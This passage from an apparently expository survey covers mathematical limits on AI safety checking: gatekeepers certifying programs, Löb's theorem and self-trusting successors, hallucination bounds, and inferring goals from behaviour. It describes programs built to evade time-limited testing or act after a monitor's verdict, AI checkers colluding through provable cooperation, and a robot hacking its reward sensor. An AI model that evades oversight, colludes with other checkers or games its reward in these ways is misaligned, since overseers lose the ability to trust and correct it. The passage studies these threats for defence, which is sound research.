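- At the first moment, M is in its starting state with its input on the tape.
- Each moment follows from the one before by M's rules.
- At some moment, M is in its halting state.

If M halts, a finite table of its run makes φ true, and otherwise no finite table does. So "not φ" is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. If a program could list all sentences that are true in every finite structure, we could decide whether M halts by running M while searching the list for "not φ", just as with the proofs of a formal system.

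The theorem is correct, but it concerns a different question from the one Melo and colleagues asked. They check all the inputs of one network with a fixed input size, whereas Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about whether a sentence holds across structures of every finite size. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide the question for any single finite structure, but argues that an AI needs the broader guarantee because it may modify itself into some other finite configuration. On a fixed computer, self-modification doesn't create that need. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, which include every version of itself that the system could write there, so the whole process is still one finite structure. The argument does apply to a system that can acquire more hardware without limit, but the proposal by Melo and colleagues doesn't cover such a system.

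Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that can decide, for every sentence, whether it holds in systems of every size, but a particular sentence may still have an easy proof. The filter is an example, since the same argument works for a model of any size.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking a single finite structure can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with input size. Melo and colleagues, who asked the same question, had already called exhaustive checking intractable.

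The paper's results on self-modification involve a similar shift. For certain rules of self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide, for every system, whether its safety status will stay the same after the next change. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. But suppose a system rewrites its model every day and cannot alter its filter or step limit. Its behaviour keeps changing, and every output still passes the judge.

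### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what a checker can do if it doesn't always have to reach a verdict. An AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper, who reads the code and decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Each entry needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a program can check in finite time. Such a rulebook can describe a set of programs exactly if the set is *confirmable*, meaning that some procedure eventually accepts every member and nothing else. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the set.

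Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

| Rule | Can certificates establish every violation? | Can certificates establish all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A violation of the "never" rule can be certified by the number of steps after which the forbidden operation occurs, which the gatekeeper can check by running the program for that long. But a program that performs the operation if and only if a halts on i is compliant exactly when a never halts on i, and no procedure can confirm that in every case.

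A finite record may not show whether a program keeps a secret or leaks it. Two runs whose reports agree so far may differ later, and if only one run has published something, the other may just be slower. A finite record also can't show whether every request gets an answer, because it can't cover all requests and an unanswered one may still get an answer later.

Pérez-Acle gives an example of an uncertifiable program that looks ordinary. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if one is not the sum of two primes. The program is compliant exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying its compliance would prove the conjecture. A test of a million steps found no violation. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, performed the forbidden operation at step 1,001.

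For rules about visible behaviour, Pérez-Acle proves that a set of programs is confirmable if and only if some finite record of events is enough to establish membership and a program can list the records that suffice. For people who write rules, this means that compliance with a requirement such as "Publish a signed statement before acting" can be certified, because nothing the program does later can undo it.

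A *sound* rulebook never certifies a program that breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle shows that if the program that checks a sound rulebook's certificates is n bits long, the rulebook fails to certify some compliant program of about n bits. This program, q, uses Kleene's recursion theorem to obtain its own text, then searches for a certificate that the rulebook would accept for q. If it finds one, it performs the forbidden operation. A sound rulebook therefore cannot certify q, so the search never ends and q never breaks the rule. q is a program version of Gödel's sentence. As with Cantor's missing row, we can add q to the rulebook, but the new rulebook will fail to certify another compliant program.

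The "about" allows for an added constant, which is large compared with a short rulebook. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each q was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker.

### Time limits and safe lists

If the rule covers only a program's first T steps, compliance is decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps and see whether it breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. Suppose a program d runs the checker on d's own text, then performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". If the verdict comes early enough for d to act on it within T steps, it is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore spend about T steps on d, up to a constant factor on standard models of a computer. Randomness doesn't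 make the unlimited rule decidable, because we could turn a randomised checker that is right at least two thirds of the time on every program into an ordinary checker that is always right.

The result also explains why limiting a program to finite memory does little to make checking practical. A program with m bits of memory that has kept the rule for 2ᵐ steps must have repeated a state, so it will keep the rule forever. But a checker that is always right may need on the order of 2ᵐ steps to establish this. In the worst case, checking the code in advance is no faster than running the program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the gatekeeper can block the forbidden operation. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

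Declining to answer is often acceptable. Pérez-Acle supposes that the gatekeeper must admit certain programs, must refuse the forbidden ones, and may admit or refuse the rest. Such a gatekeeper is possible exactly when some decidable set contains every required program and no forbidden one. For example, if the required programs are those that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise them from their text.

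Existing tools work this way. The eBPF verifier admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe, and with proof-carrying code each program comes with its own proof. However, the list leaves out compliant programs, sometimes many. Pérez-Acle examined every program-like model with three to five states, using a list that admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The list covered 71.9% of the compliant models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

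### Random programs and hostile programs

These theorems concern the worst case, but Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary testing fails. The main simulation used 2.2 million random programs, with 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they performed the forbidden operation at some point. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4, but it missed 30.2% of those of length 24. At length 24, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures exclude programs that Pérez-Acle's methods could not classify as safe or unsafe.

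Longer tests still made some errors on the rule about secrets. From 64 steps on, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined these cases in tests of 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that every program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

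Testing did much worse against programs written to defeat it. Pérez-Acle wrote a program like d against each of eight gatekeepers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that used the whole limit was ever right. One that monitored the program for half the limit was wrong every time, because the program performed the forbidden operation only after the verdict, within about three steps.

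Random strings of instructions are a poor model of the code that an AI assistant would write, and Pérez-Acle does not offer the simulation as an estimate of how deployed systems behave. The simulation shows that undecidability has little to do with most failures of short tests on random programs, since a somewhat longer test fixes them. The low error rates mean very little if the author of the code is hostile. An author who knows that the test lasts 128 steps can evade it without self-reference, by having the program count to 1,000 before it does any harm.

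### Language models that never err

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces plausible but false statements. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a diagonal argument to prove that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They treat a model as a program that returns an answer to every string, and assume a truth function f that gives the one correct answer to each string. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if its answer differs from f's for at least one string.

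The proof applies to any list of models that a program can generate, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. It uses a table like Cantor's, with models as rows and strings as columns. The function f, which gives the correct answers, is defined to differ from every entry on the diagonal, so every model on the list is wrong at least once.

A small change to the argument makes every model on the list err infinitely often. For each n, let f differ on the nth string from the answers of the first n models. The nth model is then wrong about every string except possibly the first n − 1. Since the list can consist of the training stages of a single model, every computable model has some truth function on which it errs infinitely often.

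The proof first takes the models and then defines the truth as something that disagrees with them. Whether a shark is a fish doesn't depend on the model, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must be wrong about sharks, or about any other subject chosen in advance. Xu and colleagues do name some specific tasks that are too hard for current models, such as listing all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Models whose running time is polynomial in the length of the prompt cannot do this for large n. This limit doesn't depend on the diagonal argument, because it arises from the list being too long to write in the time available.

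Xu and colleagues exempt models that never answer questions outside their training data and models that can consult outside knowledge. The second exemption holds only if the outside source contains information about f. A fixed calculator or database does not help, because the model and the tool together are another program with its own row in the table.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) first strengthen the result by showing that a single truth function can make every computable model err on infinitely many strings. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so all the models fit on one list, although no program can generate it. The truth function is not computable either, because a program that computed it would be a model that never errs.

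They then prove that training can make the probability of an error as small as we like, whatever the truth function is. They assume that the training examples have correct answers and come independently from the same probability distribution as later questions. The proof uses a very simple learner that memorises every example and returns an empty answer to any string it hasn't seen:

1. Choose a length so great that longer questions are very unlikely.
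2. There are only finitely many questions up to that length, so with enough examples the learner has very probably seen all of them except some that hardly ever occur.
3. An error can then happen only on a very long question or a very rare one, and together these have a tiny probability.

Both theorems hold because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose the first question on an infinite list comes up with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but the chance that the next question is one of them is 1 in 2²⁰, slightly less than one in a million.

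This learner needs an impractically large amount of training data. With 26 letters and a space, there are already about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the truth, no other learner can do much better in the worst case. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that real models will soon be nearly free of errors, but it does show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people see in practice. Those errors must come from the data or the training methods. A separate statistical argument gives a lower bound on the error rate of calibrated models.

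The diagonal argument is also less of a threat to language models than to a gatekeeper that checks programs, because an untrusted programmer can write a program that defeats a particular checker, but nobody can change the facts to defeat a particular language model. But an opponent can still choose the questions, and the guarantee from Suzuki and colleagues assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Someone who searches for the rare questions that a model gets wrong may find them far more often than the guarantee suggests.

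## Löb's theorem and systems that reason about themselves

A program that checks other programs may have to check one that reasons exactly as it does, such as an improved version of itself. An obvious reason to approve the other program would be that whatever that program proves is true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that what it proves is true.

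Let F be a formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and write □P for the sentence "F has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is that if F proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), then F proves P. So F can prove even this weak claim, that it is not wrong about P, only when it can also prove P.

The theorem answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin, as Ahrenbach (2024) recounts in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. Gödel's sentence G amounts to "F has no proof of G". Henkin asked whether F proves a sentence H that amounts to "F has a proof of H". F proves that H is equivalent to □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

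### The derivation

The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for all sentences A and B:

- *Necessitation*: if F proves A, then F proves □A, because F can verify any particular proof.
- *Distribution*: F proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B and a proof of A together give a proof of B.
- *Introspection*: F proves □A → □□A, because F can carry out the argument for necessitation itself.

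The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that F proves equivalent to □S → P, or "if S is provable, then P". Suppose F proves □P → P.

1. F proves S → (□S → P), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. By necessitation, F proves □(S → (□S → P)).
3. By distribution, used twice, F proves □S → (□□S → □P).
4. By introspection, F proves □S → □□S, so it also proves □S → □P.
5. F proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □S → P.
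6. This is the other side of the equivalence, so F proves S.
7. By necessitation, F proves □S.
8. From lines 5 and 7, F proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that F has no proof of 0 = 1, which is to say that F is consistent. If F proves this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

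### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that this causes trouble for an AI that acts only on what it has proved. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces this and other problems to the fact that an agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it has to reason about itself too.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a simple case. A machine M may take some action once it has proved a sentence A. M builds an assistant that uses the same formal system F as M, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The report gives M □A, the statement that A is provable in F, but F does not in general let M infer A from □A. M therefore has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though the report already implies that the check will succeed.

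M can't check a successor's proofs line by line before approving it, because those proofs don't exist yet. *Working through a small tiling result* reduces this problem to a program that answers two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts a program Y, whose code it can read, as its successor. We want the program to be *good*, meaning that it accepts the chocolate and so does every program that a chain of accepted successors can lead to. A program is then good if and only if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

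The natural design, X, accepts the chocolate and accepts Y whenever F has a proof that Y is good. If everything F proves is true, X is good. But X rejects an exact copy of itself:

1. To accept the copy, X needs a proof in F that X is good. F must then prove that, for every Y, if F has a proof that Y is good, Y is good.
2. Take Y to be a program R that refuses the chocolate. F proves "if F has a proof that R is good, then R is good".
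3. By Löb's theorem, F proves that R is good.
4. F can also read R's code and prove that R is not good, so F is inconsistent and proves everything.

One response is to give the first program a stronger theory than its successor. Let F₁ be F together with axioms that whatever F proves is true, let F₂ add the same axioms about F₁, and so on. Write Xₙ for the version of X that searches for proofs in Fₙ, with F₀ = F. Because F₁ includes axioms that whatever F₀ proves is true, it proves that X₀ accepts only good successors, so X₁ accepts X₀. Likewise, each Xₙ₊₁ accepts Xₙ. But a chain that starts with X₅ reaches X₀ after five replacements, and X₀ cannot accept a copy of itself.

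A program that uses a theory containing the axioms of every Fₙ can accept Xₙ for any n, but it has to choose a particular n, and from there the sequence of theories can descend only n more steps. Each successor can also prove less than the one before it, which is odd for a system meant to improve itself.

### Ways out that keep proofs

*Working through a small tiling result* avoids the problem by changing what the program has to prove. A program is *certified* if it accepts the chocolate and, for each successor it accepts, F proves that the successor is certified. This definition refers to itself only inside a statement about proofs, so the diagonal lemma makes it legitimate. The program X* accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor Y whenever F proves that Y is certified. For X* to accept its own copy, F must prove that, for any Y, if F proves that Y is certified, then F proves that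 Y is certified, which is trivially true.

X* cannot infer what we wanted it to, that all its later successors will accept the chocolate. We can infer this if we believe what F proves, since every program in the chain then really is certified. So the designers have to supply the trust in F that the program cannot justify for itself.

The method is also brittle. For example, X* rejects a program that accepts Y when F has a proof that F has a proof that Y is certified, because F would have to infer "F has a proof" from "F has a proof that F has a proof". For the program R, this would mean proving □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), and by Löb's theorem F would then prove its own inconsistency.

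Weaver wants a repair that works for any statement. Letting M act on □A whenever it may act on A solves the problem of the assistant, but not every problem of this kind. Suppose M may act once it has proved "for every n, A(n)". M might prove that F can prove each A(n), yet be unable to prove the general statement. No consistent system like F can always infer the general statement from the provability of each case. For example, let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in F". F can prove that each A(n) is provable. If n is not such a code, a finite calculation confirms it, and if n is such a code, F is inconsistent and proves everything. If F could then conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

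Weaver therefore adds to F the notion of an *assertible* sentence, one that has a perfect rational justification. The extended system allows the step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. It also has an axiom that all its other axioms are assertible. That axiom is assertible too, because the system asserts it, and the rule of inference preserves assertibility. By going through a proof line by line, the system can thus prove that every one of its theorems is assertible. If it proves that each A(n) is provable, it can conclude that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible, and M can act if its rules accept assertible statements.

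Weaver has to give up both the step from "assertible" to "true" and the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility. The liar paradox shows why. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, it is assertible, which contradicts L, so the system proves "not L". If the system could also infer L from "L is assertible", it would prove that L is not assertible. This is equivalent to L, so the system would have proved a contradiction. Excluded middle would let it prove that a contradiction is assertible.

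These losses matter less than they may seem, because Weaver proves that if the axioms of F are true, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible. But this proof is carried out outside the system, and as with X*, the designers get a guarantee that the machine cannot derive.

Ahrenbach applies Löb's argument to the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. If □P means "the agent knows P", the derivation needs only the self-referential sentence S, necessitation, distribution and introspection. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, provides the last three and also has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Once we allow S, the agent knows □P → P for every P, and so by Löb's theorem it knows every P, including contradictions. The standard logic of belief, KD45, allows false beliefs but has an axiom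 that agents never believe contradictions. With S, this axiom is enough to make the agent believe every P, including contradictions, by the argument of Gödel's second theorem.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid this. Banning self-reference would also work, but people understand sentences like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", and Ahrenbach wants a logic for agents like them. A logic that requires knowledge to be true and keeps necessitation and distribution must drop introspection. An agent may then know something without knowing that it knows it. This is plausible for people, but it doesn't help a machine that acts on formal proofs. Introspection is a theorem about provability in F, so a designer can't drop it.

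### Ways out that use estimates

With probabilities, distribution fails. Suppose □P means that an agent gives P a probability of at least 90 percent. If A and A → B each have a probability of 90 percent, B may have a probability of only 80 percent, so line 3 of the derivation no longer follows. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Distribution holds for a probability of exactly 100 percent, so the agent has to leave some room for doubt for this step to fail.

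*Logical Induction* formalizes a kind of self-trust, in which a procedure for assigning probabilities to sentences learns to defer to its own later probabilities. Conditional on its probability for a sentence exceeding p on a certain later day, its present probability for that sentence is at least about p. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the procedure's day-n probability that F has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability that F is consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

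These guarantees are about the long run. They limit the total effect of bad predictions but not when those predictions happen (see *Working through a small tiling result*), so a successor could do damage on day 1,000 without violating any of them.

Reflective oracles are reliable from the start, except for their random replies at the threshold. Two agents can use the same oracle to predict each other, so neither needs a weaker theory. However, no program can compute the oracle.

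Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a *heuristic estimator*, which is closer to everyday mathematical guesswork. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. The estimator treats two quantities as independent unless an argument shows that they are related. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30 percent.

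The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone notices that one number in each such pair is even. An agent that acts on estimates like these doesn't need a proof that all its successor's conclusions are true, but it has to be ready to revise those estimates. Revision may also make them worse. Christiano and colleagues expect even a good estimator to sometimes become less accurate after a valid argument. They list six properties an estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator that has them all.

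### Cooperation through provability

Löb's theorem can also be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 points and the other loses 1. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

In one version of the game, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. A program called CliqueBot, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, the programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. But CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even if the two always act alike.

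DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When it plays a copy of itself, each copy's cooperation depends on finding a proof that the other will cooperate. Let C be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If proofs can be any length, C is equivalent to □C, so C is a Henkin sentence. By Löb's theorem, F proves C, and both copies cooperate.

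A reflective oracle would not determine whether the two copies cooperate. Suppose each copy asks the oracle whether the other's probability of cooperating is above one half, and cooperates if the reply is yes. Both then cooperate if the oracle always replies yes and defect if it always replies no, so either reply is correct.

Real programs can search only a limited number of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, under assumptions about how efficiently F can check its own proofs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove the required properties for a particular proof system. They show that if a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that fact in a number of symbols that is polynomial in n, of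 degree 16. Two copies of DupocBot therefore cooperate whenever their limit of k symbols is large enough.

Their work is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of its about 159,000 lines, while people designed the definitions and the statements to prove. The work also settles two questions that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022.

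When DupocBot plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged throughout. In this proof system, exchanging the two words in a proof gives another proof of the same length. So either both programs find the proofs they search for or neither does, and in both cases they choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, which rules out the case where DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects.

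The other question concerned DupocBot and DIMCID. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had given an example in which DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every program once its limit is large enough. If there is a proof that DIMCID defects, then "I cooperate" is provably false, so the implication is provable whatever the opponent does, and DIMCID defects. So "DIMCID defects" is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. DupocBot therefore defects too.

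Some pairs remain undecided because a program may need to prove that another program's search will fail. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects, but any proof that it defects must be longer than k symbols. How much longer such proofs must be is connected to the open question of whether F can prove, in about n symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction of up to n symbols.

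Duclaux and colleagues argue that cooperation between programs can be dangerous, because in this game it represents collusion if AI agents are meant to check one another. They simulated populations drawn from eight programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In one series, a program cooperated if it assigned a probability of at least 80 percent to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. When the information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48 percent, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. This sharp threshold depends on assuming that the undecided searches fail. If they succeed, full cooperation still appears when programs know enough about each other, but not at a single threshold.

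### Systems that do not act on proofs

A trained neural network doesn't draw its conclusions from fixed axioms. It may accept A and A → B without accepting B, so distribution can fail, and Löb's theorem then does not rule out the network approving a copy of itself. The obstacle therefore matters mainly if a system has good reason to demand proofs.

The best reason is that small risks add up. If each of a million replacements has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* suggests that probabilities would be enough if the risk shrank fast enough from one generation to the next. For example, if the first replacement has a 0.5 percent chance of going wrong and the chance halves with each later one, the total risk stays below 1 percent. But each generation would then need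 better evidence than the last.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) doubts that an agent's proofs about its environment would be more reliable than statistical calculations, because the agent has to assume prior probabilities for what it observes and assume that its memory is reliable. This objection is strong when the goal concerns the outside world. It is weaker when the goal concerns a property of a program's text, as in the chocolate example, because the proof then depends on little more than the axioms and the hardware.

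In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, one defender of this research concedes that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the obstacle brings anyone closer to safe AI. The defender argues that the obstacle is at least a precise problem, so researchers can check whether a proof works.

Demski and colleagues try to prove self-trust for agents that maximise expected utility. One of their agents chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that only outward behaviour affects how well a policy does. Any policy that involves self-modification therefore does only as well as another that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But since the agent makes only one choice, it has no later decision to trust.

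Another agent chooses each action separately and can get stuck. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red. To prove that this agent doesn't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues assume that no such traps exist. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

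## Inferring goals from behaviour when several goals fit

Diagonal arguments establish limits on what a program can compute or prove. Another proof pattern relies on underdetermination, where different hypotheses produce the same evidence, so even unlimited data and computing power can't determine which one is true. In alignment, the hypotheses are often about what a person wants, and the evidence is what the person does.

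### The general argument

An underdetermination proof has three steps:

1. Take a hypothesis about something hidden, such as a person's preferences.
2. Find a change to the hidden thing that leaves the probability of every possible piece of evidence the same.
3. Any method that relies on the evidence alone then gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, before and after the change. If the two cases need different answers, the method must fail in one of them.

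Lynch's proofs about distributed systems use this pattern. A process that receives the same information in two different runs must respond the same way in both. Similarly, if two AI models behave identically on every test, an evaluator who relies only on those tests must judge them the same way, even if their goals differ. The second step of the proof requires most of the ingenuity.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of a lower bound on the error. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same evidence, but the best action is a₀ in one and a different action, a₁, in the other. The method's choice depends only on the evidence, so it chooses each action a with the same probability Q(a) in both worlds. It is therefore right with probability Q(a₀) in the first world and Q(a₁) in the second. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so in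 at least one world the method is wrong with probability at least 1/2. Choosing between a₀ and a₁ with a fair coin toss achieves this bound. If there are k such worlds, each with a different best action, the same argument shows that the method is wrong with probability at least 1 − 1/k in at least one of them.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because its distribution is the same in both worlds. It can help to have a reliable statement from the person, an experiment whose results would differ between the two worlds, or a good reason to rule one world out.

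### A person who always picks tea

Suppose a person always picks tea over coffee, and an assistant has to choose a drink for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two hidden parts. One is a reward function. The other is a *planner*, the map from a reward function to a policy, which carries all of the person's rationality and biases. At least three combinations fit the tea drinker:

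| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Best drink to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Rational: picks the option with the higher reward | Tea |
| −1 | 1 | Anti-rational: picks the option with the lower reward | Coffee |
| 0 | 0 | Indifferent: picks tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

Watching someone choose drinks for another year would not show whether they are a rational planner, who picks the drink with the highest reward, or an anti-rational planner with reversed rewards, who picks the one with the lowest. Offering other drinks doesn't help either, because both planners always make the same choice.

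Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof, which they call "trivial", uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. The richness assumption is that every map from reward functions to policies counts as a possible planner, including maps that ignore their input. They also assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works, so the problem can't be a shortage of data.

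They regard the theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Here the "ought" is the person's reward function and the "is" is their behaviour.

### At least half the maximum regret

An assistant that doesn't know the reward function can look for a cautious policy that does fairly well whatever the person wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a bound on how well this can work. The paper studies agents whose reward signal may be false. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

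The *regret* of a policy is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would have. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward function and any corruption of the signal are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy can have. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a run of t steps, the proof goes as follows:

1. Give each world a twin with the same environment. Where the true reward is r, the twin's true reward is 1 − r. The corruption in the twin first turns 1 − r back into r and then does what it did in the original, so the agent sees the same signal in both worlds.
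2. A policy therefore acts in the same way in both. If it collects G in the original world, it collects t − G in the twin.
3. Let M be the most and m the least that any policy can collect in the original. The most that any policy can collect in the twin is t − m.
4. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the twin. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2.
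5. M − m is the largest regret possible in the original world. Choosing the world where it is largest gives the bound.

The shower may be worthless and the robot's sensor broken there, but the reward signal fits equally well if the shower is truly good and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to inferring preferences, where a biased policy replaces the corrupted signal. Serving the tea drinker the wrong drink loses 2 units of reward. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 unit on average whether the person loves or hates tea, and no other rule has a better worst case.

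Everitt and colleagues call their result "not surprising", because the signal has no connection to the true reward if every corruption is possible. They conclude that the relationship between the signal and the true reward should be stated exactly. Some such assumptions are still too weak. Even if the designers know that certain states give correct rewards and that only a limited number of others are corrupt, an agent that reasons correctly from its observations can come close to the maximum regret. When the corruption comes from systematic sensor errors, richer data can sometimes solve the problem completely.

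### No-free-lunch theorems

Everitt and colleagues named their theorem after a family of results by David Wolpert and William Macready about what happens when we make no assumptions. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready show that all algorithms that look for the highest or lowest value of a function perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. According to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, this holds when the sets of possible inputs and outputs are finite and an algorithm never looks at the same point twice.

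Suppose each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the boxes from left to right and another from right to left. Each finds their first prize in the first box they open in four arrangements, in the second in two and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no prize. No other order does better, because every combination of contents is equally common and an open box gives no information about a closed one. We can change the contents of the closed boxes without changing the evidence so far, which is the second step of the general argument.

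These theorems concern averages. Everitt and colleagues prove a worst-case bound, but their twin worlds also give an average result. Any policy that collects G in one world collects t − G in the other, so every policy averages t/2 over the pair.

Wolpert and Macready (1997) state in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any gain an algorithm makes on one class of problems is offset by its performance on another. This matters only if the other class is likely to come up. Igel and Toussaint (2004) state in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that, when all functions in a finite set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average, by every measure of performance, if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any of its functions' values among the points always gives a function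 in the set. A set of smooth landscapes usually fails this test, because shuffling the heights of a smooth landscape makes it jagged, so some algorithms can do better than others on such a set. Wolpert and Macready conclude in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that doing better than random search requires knowledge of the specific problem.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem is to assume that simple hypotheses are more likely than complicated ones (Occam's razor). Most jagged objective functions take a long list of numbers to describe, so this assumption gives them little weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this approach does not work for inferring preferences.

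They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. For any policy π, they build three degenerate pairs of a planner and a reward function:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |
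| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other |

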